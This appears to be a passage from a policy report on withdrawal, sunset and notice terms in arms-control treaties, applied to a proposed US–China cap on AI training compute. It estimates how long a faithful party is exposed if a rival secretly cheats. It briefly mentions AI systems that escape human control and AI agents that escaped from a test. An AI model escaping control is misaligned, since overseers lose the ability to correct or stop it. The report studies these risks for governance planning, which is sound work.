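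Helfer also explains why a government might withdraw openly when it could cheat in secret. Withdrawal is lawful, so other parties cannot punish it as a breach, and it usually harms the government's reputation less. A rival's open withdrawal is much safer for a faithful party than hidden cheating, because the faithful party learns of it immediately. Negotiators therefore have a reason not to make withdrawal too hard. But if they make it too easy, parties will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into complying.

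### How six arms agreements ended or survived

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gave notice | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite by a 1995 decision | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
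| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Five years | Six months | It expired in October 1977, but both sides kept to its limits |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Different end dates for different limits | No withdrawal clause | The United States left in 2018 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | It expired on 5 February 2026 |

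The Washington treaty allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to want equality, but the treaty had no way to adjust the ratio as Japan's power grew. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice, just in time to end the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. The long notice period gave the other powers time to negotiate the 1936 London treaty, which let them exceed its limits if Japan did.

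SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a fuller treaty. SALT I expired before they finished, but in September 1977 each government had announced that it would keep to the limits if the other did. The United States never ratified SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, but both sides largely respected the limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The limits lasted almost nine years longer than planned, probably because neither side found them very restrictive. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both countries kept adding them to the missiles they were allowed.

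The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Like most arms control agreements, it let a party leave if that party decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Work began on an interceptor site in Alaska two days after the withdrawal took effect, and the first interceptors were in place in 2004. Russia had six months' formal notice of the withdrawal, then about two more years before it faced even a few new interceptors. It also declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

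A notice period gives other governments time to respond to a withdrawal, but they may not use it, and the withdrawing state may try to shorten it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it counted the earlier notice and said that only one day remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

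The Iran deal's main limits were due to end one after another. The cap on working centrifuges was to last 10 years, the limits on uranium enrichment and stocks 15, monitoring of centrifuge parts 20, and monitoring of uranium ore 25. Inspectors would still have been watching after Iran was free to expand. Critics objected that Iran could wait for the limits to end and then build a large programme legally. President Trump cited the sunsets as one reason for leaving the deal in 2018. The end dates had made the deal easier for Iran to accept but harder to defend in Washington. Iran broke the main limits long before any of them expired, so it is unknown what it would have done once they ended.

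New START's extension took effect on 3 February 2021, only two days before the treaty would have expired, and the treaty did not provide for another. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to its limits for a further year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had made no formal agreement when the treaty expired. That day, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Less than a week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

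This resembled the conditional restraint of 1977, but it was riskier because inspections and data exchanges had already stopped, so each government had to rely largely on its own intelligence. Mutual restraint may continue after a treaty expires, but the inspectors' right to visit ends with the treaty unless the parties give it a later end date.

### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

Proposals to limit AI usually describe the limits in much more detail than how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) tries to fill this gap. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing used in training runs, while some weaker countries stay outside. No signatory can remotely switch off another's chips, so a signatory that broke the agreement would mainly lose reputation.

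Under this kind of agreement, the parties can loosen the limits gradually by raising the cap. Finke judges possible conditions for doing so by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: the parties can tell, and agree, whether it has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out, so they have less reason to cheat.
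- Precedent: earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. The US and Chinese governments have not yet acted as if they do. Two suspicious rivals might well care more about verifiability, since an accurate condition is not much use if they cannot agree whether it has been met.

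| Condition | What would loosen the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition | The consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A set date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A party's decision that it has to leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | A period without serious harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
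| Global AI project | The creation of a joint, monitored project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Better safety research and a more resilient society | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Conditions that a new body proposes during the agreement | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and he rates the precedent for having no set condition as low in his text but medium in his table. Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that progress. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had relied on the first result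 would have loosened its limits too soon.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because current models may cause little harm while larger ones would be dangerous. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A joint global project would let governments slow down together, but it could become more powerful than any of its members, so they might never create it.

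Finke therefore recommends combining several of these ideas. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave at any time on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

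Finke's idea of deferring the details comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research. They agreed to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, he reverses the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for loosening them later.

The weak point is that an extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse to extend. Negotiators could reverse the default so that the cap continued until all parties agreed to raise it, but then a government that benefited from the cap could block any change. China would probably worry about this if the cap preserved an American lead.

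### Why four months?

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, he puts the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. With four months' notice, a signatory that gave notice as soon as construction began would be released from the agreement at about the time the fastest builder finished.

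A real government would take time to react. If it took two months to notice the site and one to decide, it would be free of the commitment after seven months. That would be three months too late for the fastest site but five months early for one that took a year.

The same four-month notice period would have to protect a party whose rival left. Suppose China gave notice. If the United States had a reserve that it could restart in one month, American companies would be ready three months before the limits ended. If they had to build a new data centre instead, and that took 12 months, they would be ready eight months after the limits ended.

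Four months is fairly short by historical standards. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. A short period makes sense if the main danger comes from outside the agreement, and a longer one if the parties mostly fear each other. Negotiators could provide for both by letting the parties raise the cap immediately, if all of them agreed, when an outsider approached it. A party that wanted to leave alone would have to wait 12 months.

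Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, partly because he regards the Washington Naval Treaty as fairly successful. That treaty had no early exit, but it eventually let a single party end it for everyone, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. Omitting the clause would not completely rule out withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that parties cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, but it makes an exception for fundamental changes they did not foresee. Finke suggests that an outsider catching up might qualify, but a government would find it hard to call that unforeseen after years of debate about the danger.

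His summaries of past treaties also contain some errors. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three. He says that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the Washington treaty's initial term was about 14 years. He also implies that a 2002 treaty replaced START I, which ran its full 15 years until December 2009. None of these errors affects the four-month calculation, although the correct NPT figure makes four months look slightly less unusual for a security agreement.

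### An agreement that is very hard to leave

Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in their draft treaty, which has no end date. Its executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to amend it. The parties would review it every three years. If they disagreed about whether AI had become safe enough, the limits would stay, whereas under Finke's plan they would end.

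A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice by citing extraordinary events. During that year it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. If it tried to do so after leaving, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

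These terms protect the remaining parties far better than notice alone, if the departing country obeys them. But a government that wants to leave in order to build advanced AI has little reason to hand over its chips first. It could break the treaty openly, or cheat in secret and keep the chips for longer. This is the problem Helfer identifies with exit terms that are too strict. The draft would also trap a faithful party that had lost confidence in its rival, because that party could leave lawfully only by giving up the chips it needed to catch up.

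Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea. One of them has also said publicly that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it chose. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. Any of these could let the remaining parties react much faster, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use the same controls in an unrelated dispute.

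### Preparing for the end date

A known end date lets every party prepare to start an arms race the next day. Britain laid the keels of two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired. Japanese designers had started work on the Yamato in 1934. Neither government had to break the treaty's limits on finished ships to prepare, because planning and design were legal.

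Finke warns that AI companies would do the same if they expected an agreement to lapse. Under his five-year term, a company that needed 12 months to build a data centre would start by the end of year four. It could also order chips, collect data and test its training code, then begin a very large run as soon as the cap ended. The parties might have to restrict these preparations too, and those restrictions would be harder to enforce than the cap. The end date would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

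If both sides prepared equally for the agreement to end, a faithful party would suffer little direct harm, though the agreement would be weaker. The larger danger is that one side prepares while the other expects renewal. Deciding early would reduce this danger. START I required its parties to meet at least a year before expiry to consider an extension. If two governments had to decide whether to renew a five-year agreement by the end of year four, both would have a year to prepare if either refused. Inspectors could also report new construction and chip deliveries during the final year. Scher and colleagues would let their proposed council limit annual chip production, partly to prevent any country from building up a large stock before withdrawing.

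### Does cooperation unravel before it ends?

A sunset brings back the last-step problem, but the possibility of renewal can still give a party a reason to comply. In the earlier example, cheating gained a party 10 and continued cooperation was worth 36 after discounting. Just before a sunset, a party gets that 36 only if the agreement is renewed. If a detected breach would prevent renewal, a party does better by complying when it thinks renewal is otherwise more than about 28 per cent likely (10 ÷ 36).

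If both sides expect the agreement to lapse, that incentive disappears, and each has reason to cheat before the other does. Past agreements have fared better than this suggests. The coffee exporters renewed their agreement several times, and the superpowers kept to SALT I's limits after it had expired. Russia seems to have largely respected New START's warhead limit even after suspending the treaty over Ukraine.

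Negotiators can also avoid a fixed end date. From 1937, the Washington treaty would have continued until two years after any party gave notice. An AI agreement could work this way from the start, with a six-month notice period, for example. Until a party gave notice, the end would always be at least six months away, and nobody could plan for a particular date. The temptation to cheat would return after notice, so inspections would need to become more frequent until the agreement ended.

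### Threatening to leave

A party can use a withdrawal clause to demand concessions without intending to leave. North Korea's notice of withdrawal in 1993 brought it direct talks with the United States, which led to the Agreed Framework the following year. Helfer's example is the International Labour Organization, a UN agency that depended heavily on American money. The United States gave notice in 1975, left in 1977 and rejoined in 1980 after the organisation had changed some of its policies.

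Threats to withdraw can also fail. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, it said it could have grounds to withdraw if there was no fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. No such agreement came in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years. It had little reason to leave while it still found the treaty useful.

In an AI agreement, the side that would lose less from a renewed race could make the more credible threat to end it. The United States, for example, might use its larger supply of chips to demand trade concessions from China. Beijing would have good reason to take the threat seriously if American companies also wanted to resume training. Shorter terms give each government more chances to make such demands, because each renewal is an opportunity. A two-year agreement renewed quarterly would have seven renewals.

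A few rules could make threats to withdraw less useful. The parties could ban withdrawal during the first year. They could also require a government that cancelled its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decided to leave, which would have closed North Korea's one-day loophole. Inspectors could stay for some months after a withdrawal, as they would have stayed under the Iran deal after its limits expired. The threatened party's best protection, however, is its own reserve, because if it can resume training by the time the notice period ends, it has less reason to offer its rival concessions to stay.

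## Whether the limits hold when AI gains are fast and irreversible

A reserve that is ready within a month protects a country well if little changes in a month. A lot might change in a month with AI, because AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI. The missile examples assumed a steady pace of change, so they don't show whether a capped commitment would still limit a faithful party's losses.

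Applying the exposure formula to AI requires a unit of progress. In the cases below, a month of progress is what leading laboratories achieved in an average month before AI research began to speed up. A rival working at twice that pace makes two months of progress per calendar month.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

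The gap looked smaller after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that American models had reached Kimi K3's level on Epoch's index only 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic had released a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. Scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would need almost nine months from that release to match it, or 11 months based on the trend for Chinese models as a group.

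The estimates differ partly because a leader that speeds up builds its lead faster than a slower rival can close it. If American laboratories double their pace for 3.5 months, China needs seven months at the old pace to make the same progress. A government considering a freeze should estimate how long its rival needs to catch up, which may be longer than the lead took to build.

The measured gap also depends on the test. On an index weighted towards coding and office-style tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record, but a gap in scores does not translate directly into months. Kimi K3 was far behind on cyberattack tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment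 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Public tests may overstate the abilities of models whose weights anyone can download, which include most of the best Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. American companies also use their best models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before anyone outside the company did.

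The lead may have grown since the summer. In November Washington and American AI companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, thinks the lead is growing to nine months, from three to six. Seven months is still a reasonable figure for the examples, though the true lead could easily be four months or 11.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

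The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

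That interval understates the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. IFP noted that Epoch AI's index, which covers many developers, had shown no recent speed-up by August.

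OpenAI published its own figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cautioned that overall progress will probably not keep up with the rise in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

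These reports are fairly good evidence that at least one leading American company has sped up. They offer little evidence about China, and less about a secret project there. A cheater could plausibly double its pace, so that danger is worth planning for, but the evidence is too thin to forecast how fast a cheater would go.

### Working the cases

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and freezes its frontier development, while China promises the same but secretly keeps its old pace. China catches up in seven months, or in three and a half if it doubles its pace. If the United States only slows to half speed and China keeps its old pace, the lead lasts 14 months.

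China starts seven months behind, so it has no lead to use up. If it freezes and the United States secretly continues at the old pace, China will be 11 months behind after four months and 19 months behind after a year. The table shows the American lead when the United States is the faithful party, and the Chinese deficit when China is.

| What the faithful party and its rival do | How long a seven-month US lead lasts | US position after 4 / 12 months | China's deficit after 4 / 12 months |
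|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes; rival keeps its old pace | 7 months | 3 ahead / 5 behind | 11 / 19 |
| Freezes; rival doubles its pace | 3.5 months | 1 behind / 17 behind | 15 / 31 |
| Slows to half speed; rival keeps its old pace | 14 months | 5 ahead / 1 ahead | 9 / 13 |
| Slows to half speed; rival doubles its pace | 4.7 months | 1 ahead / 11 behind | 13 / 25 |
| Freezes; rival's secret project runs at quarter speed | 28 months | 6 ahead / 4 ahead | 8 / 10 |

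In each row the two countries lose the same amount of progress, but they would probably judge the loss differently. Washington might accept a four-month loss because it would still be ahead. Beijing would start behind and fall further back, so it may ask for faster inspections than Washington thinks necessary.

Slowing down instead of stopping helps less when the rival is fast. It halves the faithful party's loss if the rival keeps its old pace, but reduces it by only a quarter if the rival's pace doubles. If the faithful party stopped with a seven-month lead, the lead would last 6.4 months at the low end of METR's estimates, with the rival working 1.1 times as fast as before, and 2.4 months at the high end, with the rival working 2.9 times as fast.

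These cases still assume that the rival's speed stays constant after it starts cheating. If the rival instead began at the old pace and doubled its speed every six months, a frozen American lead would last about five months. Responding after three months would limit the loss to 3.6 months of progress at the old pace, while responding after 12 months would raise it to 26. Taking four times as long to respond would therefore lose about seven times as much, because the rival would gain more in each month of delay than in the month before.

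### Could a secret project run at full speed?

A secret project in China would probably run well below full speed, mainly because it would be short of chips. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest data centres in the country, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei as a whole will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

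China makes up part of the shortage by renting computing abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), estimated this at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A secret project could hardly rely on rented chips, since their owners could notice a huge training run and cut it off. Smuggled chips would suit it better. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of an H100, $3 billion would buy about 96,000, roughly the number in the cluster described earlier that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. The smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers, so a secret project would first have to collect them in one place.

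Nobody knows how much a shortage of chips slows research. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, which is only a guess, a project with 7 per cent of a rival's chips would work at about a quarter of the rival's speed. The last row of the table would then be closer to the truth than the second. The project would also lose its customers' money and feedback, and it could not recruit openly.

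If AI agents can watch training runs and write much of the code, fewer people need to know about a secret project, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. But a project that replaced staff with agents would need more chips, which inspectors can count. Some OpenAI researchers use $23,000 worth of AI in a day, according to Udinmwen.

Chinese officials have more reason to fear full-speed cheating. An American company that hid 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power would be hiding about as much as the whole of Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, has. An inspection good enough to reassure Washington about China might therefore miss an American project of that size.

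### Three kinds of irreversible gain

A cheater can keep some of its gains after the faithful party responds. Whether this defeats a cap depends on what it keeps.

A cheater might gain knowledge that it can't give back. Suppose a secret project finds a training method that needs only a third of the usual computing. After it is caught, the cheater can shut down its cluster, but its researchers still know the method. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could now legally train a model that would once have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the faithful party has lost only a limited amount, and it can reduce that loss by making the same discovery, hiring people who know the method or lowering the other side's cap.

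A finished model is another gain that is hard to reverse. A cheater can copy its weights to a few disks before inspectors arrive, and no penalty will recover every copy. But a stored model does not improve by itself. If it is five months ahead of the faithful party's best model, the faithful party can match it after about five months at the old pace, provided the cheater stops improving it. Until then the cheater has an advantage and could use the model to speed up its own research, so the response has to limit that research too.

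Releasing the weights publicly gives the faithful party a copy, but it also gives one to criminals and terrorists, so it hurts that party's competitive position less than its safety. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months. If both governments wanted to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, an agreement to delay only their closed models would therefore delay its spread only briefly.

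The third possibility is a capability that prevents any later response. A country might develop AI that can disable its rival's data centres, neutralise its rival's nuclear forces or improve itself so quickly that the rival can never catch up. The faithful party would still have the right to resume training, and perhaps a reserve ready to use, but neither would help. Only this kind of gain defeats a cap outright, because once the cheater has the capability, the faithful party's loss no longer depends on how quickly it responds.

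A cap can still work if the response comes earlier. Suppose a country must be 12 months of progress ahead to prevent a response, and the United States starts seven months ahead. If China cheated by doubling its pace while the United States stayed frozen, it would need 19 months of progress, which would take nine and a half months. If the United States cheated in the same way, it would need only five more months of progress, which would take two and a half months. Inspections and triggers that protected the United States could therefore be far too slow to protect China.

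No one knows how large an AI lead must be before the other side can no longer respond. American models have been at least four months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, and at times 14 months ahead, but China can still respond. This suggests that a lead of a few months has not been decisive so far. But a small lead could matter more as AI becomes more powerful, just as a one-year lead matters more with a new weapon than with a better calculator.

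People disagree about how likely such a sudden advantage is. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 per cent of the tasks involved by 2032, according to IFP. Improvement might then keep accelerating, but IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only keep progress on its current trend, or that data shortages would slow it. Progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also fail to carry over to messier work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, says it is still unclear whether the strongest version of self-improvement will happen, though many people in San Francisco take it very seriously.

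Even if a cheater gained a huge lead in software, the other country might still be able to respond. It would still have submarines at sea, and it could cut off chip supplies or threaten the cheater's data centres. The arrival of very capable AI is therefore not automatically decisive, but relying on these responses for protection would be much more dangerous than resuming research.

### Which designs are fast enough?

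The devices from arms control can greatly reduce reaction time, but only if negotiators combine several of them. The slow version below resembles many past agreements but omits some of their worst delays. The fast version combines monthly inspections, penalties that return by default and idle chips. Both assume that inspectors catch the breach at their next visit.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
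|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 months | 1 month |
| Decision | 6 months | 1 month |
| Restart | 12 months, in a new data centre | 1 month, from a reserve |
| Total reaction time | 21 months | 3 months |
| Loss under a freeze, rival at its old pace | 21 months of progress | 3 |
| Loss under a freeze, rival at double pace | 42 months of progress | 6 |

With the fast version, the United States would still be a month ahead if it froze completely while its rival moved at twice the old pace. If the rival moved at 2.9 times the old pace, the United States would end up almost two months behind. So even a very good design barely protects the leader against the worst speeds METR considered, and it leaves China 13 months behind if the United States cheats at double pace.

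If Washington were willing to lose at most half of its seven-month lead during a freeze, it would have 3.5 months to react to a rival advancing at the old pace. Quarterly steps would use up three of those months, leaving two weeks for everything else. If the rival moved twice as fast, Washington would have about seven and a half weeks, so even monthly steps would be tight. Leicht makes a similar point about domestic oversight when he asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

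Discretionary triggers are usually much too slow for fast AI gains. The naval powers took over a year to respond to Japan's battleships, and the United States took more than five years to suspend the INF treaty. The final stage of the Iran snapback took 30 days, which would be quick enough only if a government started it at once.

A trigger based on AI speeding up AI research would be harder to apply than one based on chips or access. In its published risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already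 passed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review came out just over 16 weeks after 15 July, even though METR had unusually good access and the company's cooperation. Two rival governments would take longer to agree, and the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that the task is getting harder.

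A country that waits for inspectors before taking its next step loses no ground, because it keeps working in the meantime. But the limit may arrive too late. Monitoring equipment for existing chips might take almost two years to design, test and start fitting. If AI progress doubled in speed, laboratories would make nearly four years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time, and a cap that seemed cautious at the start might permit dangerous models by the end. Counting and sealing chips is less affected by this delay because it can begin now.

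Finke's four-month notice period would protect a party whose rival gave notice and kept to the limits until it left. It would be dangerous for a party that suspected cheating but could not prove it. If the United States froze its AI development, gave notice and waited, a rival that cheated by continuing at its old pace would gain four months of progress. A rival moving at double that pace would gain eight, more than the whole American lead. The agreement therefore needs to let a party leave faster when its rival refuses inspectors, so that the notice period applies only when there is no sign of a breach.

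A reserve that shortens restart time is worth more as progress accelerates. Cutting restart time from 12 months to one reduces a rival's gain by 11 months of progress at the old pace, or by the equivalent of 22 months if the rival is moving twice as fast. But a cheater could use its own reserve just as quickly.

### Pledges ranked by exposure

The easiest way to reduce exposure is to promise less. The table ranks five kinds of pledge from least to most exposure for a faithful party. The last column assumes that the reaction time is three months, as in the fast version, and that a limit on training slows the faithful party to half speed.

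| Pledge | What a faithful party gives up | Progress lost if the rival cheats at old / double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Information about its failures and weaknesses | None directly |
| Shared testing | Test methods, and some knowledge of what its models can do | None directly |
| Limits on releases | Sales and users' feedback, while training continues | Little, unless lost revenue slows research |
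| Limits on training | Part of its speed | 1.5 / 4.5 months |
| Full halt | All of its speed | 3 / 6 months |

Incident reporting can still harm the faithful party. A country that reports how its AI agents escaped from a test shows its rival where its security is weak, and it can't take the report back. A rival that reports nothing gets this information without sharing any of its own. But the faithful party can stop reporting immediately, and it keeps training AI throughout.

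Shared testing ranks slightly higher because a good test for dangerous abilities can also show someone how to build them. The two countries could limit this risk by testing their models separately with an agreed method and exchanging only the results. A government that received false results might underestimate its rival's models, but it would not have slowed its own AI development.

Release limits protect the faithful party better than their place in the ranking suggests, because breaches are easier to see. A secret training run may go unnoticed for months, but a public release is visible within hours, so the faithful party can release its own model soon afterwards, though it would lose some customers to whoever came first. A rival could still break a limit on use without any visible release by using a model only inside its laboratories or its military. Holding back American models would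 also give Chinese developers fewer answers to learn from by distillation, so a release limit might preserve the American lead. Chinese negotiators would notice that, and they might also object that many Chinese companies depend on publishing weights to attract users.

A training limit exposes a faithful party to much greater losses, although how much greater depends on what the party may still do. If a cap on computing leaves researchers free to improve methods and smaller models, their progress may slow by less than half. A limit that also restricts research, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, comes close to a full halt. A halt also leads staff to leave and skills to decline, as American weapons designers found between 1958 and 1961.

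The less risky pledges generally do less about fast progress. An incident hotline, for example, offers little to a government that fears self-improving AI, except perhaps earlier warning. Still, the less risky pledges could make the riskier ones easier to adopt, since officials who have checked each other's reports for a year would know more about whether to trust a cap on training.

### Different ways to limit pace

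Leicht thinks a middle course between doing nothing and a full halt is possible. He sees a pause as a likely blunder because a country may have to resume in a worse position, whereas pacing lets it adjust its speed to how good its safeguards are. He distinguishes three methods, which affect exposure differently.

- **Input limits** put less computing power or other resources into developing AI. They are easy to measure and agree on, and the chips can go on serving customers. A faithful party could switch them back to research in days, so its restart time is short. But Leicht thinks companies could evade such limits fairly easily. For example, a laboratory might count a model as serving customers while it also produces training data for the next one.
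- **Safety gates** require a model to meet a standard before development continues. A careful country may wait much longer at a gate than a careless one, so nobody knows in advance how much it could lose. Negotiators could limit the loss by giving each gate a maximum waiting time, but then a model might go ahead without meeting the standard.
- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given period. They match the exposure formula best, because they hold both countries to the same known speed and neither has to stop. Their weakness is measurement. If METR cannot tell from inside Anthropic whether the pace has risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3, inspectors could hardly enforce a limit of 1.5 in another country.

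He recommends using all three in sequence. For a US–China agreement, input limits seem the best place to start, because governments can already estimate how much computing power a site has. Those limits would tighten gradually, so neither side would be much exposed at first, and inspectors could use the time to develop the measurements that speed limits need.

IFP also prefers an adjustable approach, which would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm, and move computing power and staff to safety work or useful applications only if a company crossed one. People who disagree about the future could accept the same rule, because someone who thinks AI research will never accelerate dangerously expects the limit never to apply and should see little downside in agreeing to it. This works less well between rivals, because each would have to trust the other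 to admit that it had crossed the threshold.

### How long would a slowdown have to last?

Much of the disagreement over pledges is about how much time safety work needs. If a few months are enough, the United States could slow down without China. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants in law would use only part of a seven-month lead. IFP would tighten chip controls and counter distillation to extend that lead. Leicht thinks the lead is already large enough that Congress and the White House may be willing to constrain AI without a deal with China.

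Lifland and Scher and colleagues think much more time is necessary. If the United States alone slowed to half speed for three years, it would fall 18 months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is far more than its lead, so China would move ahead if it kept its old pace. On this view, only an international agreement can provide enough time. An agreement that long would give the parties many more opportunities to cheat, and any limit on training would become less restrictive each year as methods improved. One can consistently believe that a long slowdown is necessary and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe for a faithful party.

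A well-designed agreement could protect the leader if AI accelerates at METR's central estimate, which lies between mild and extreme acceleration. Others would sign nothing, as R Street recommends, and can point out that limits may be unnecessary if acceleration is mild and that no government will react in time if it is extreme. This objection is strongest against a full halt and weak against incident reports or shared tests, which leave both countries free to keep training.

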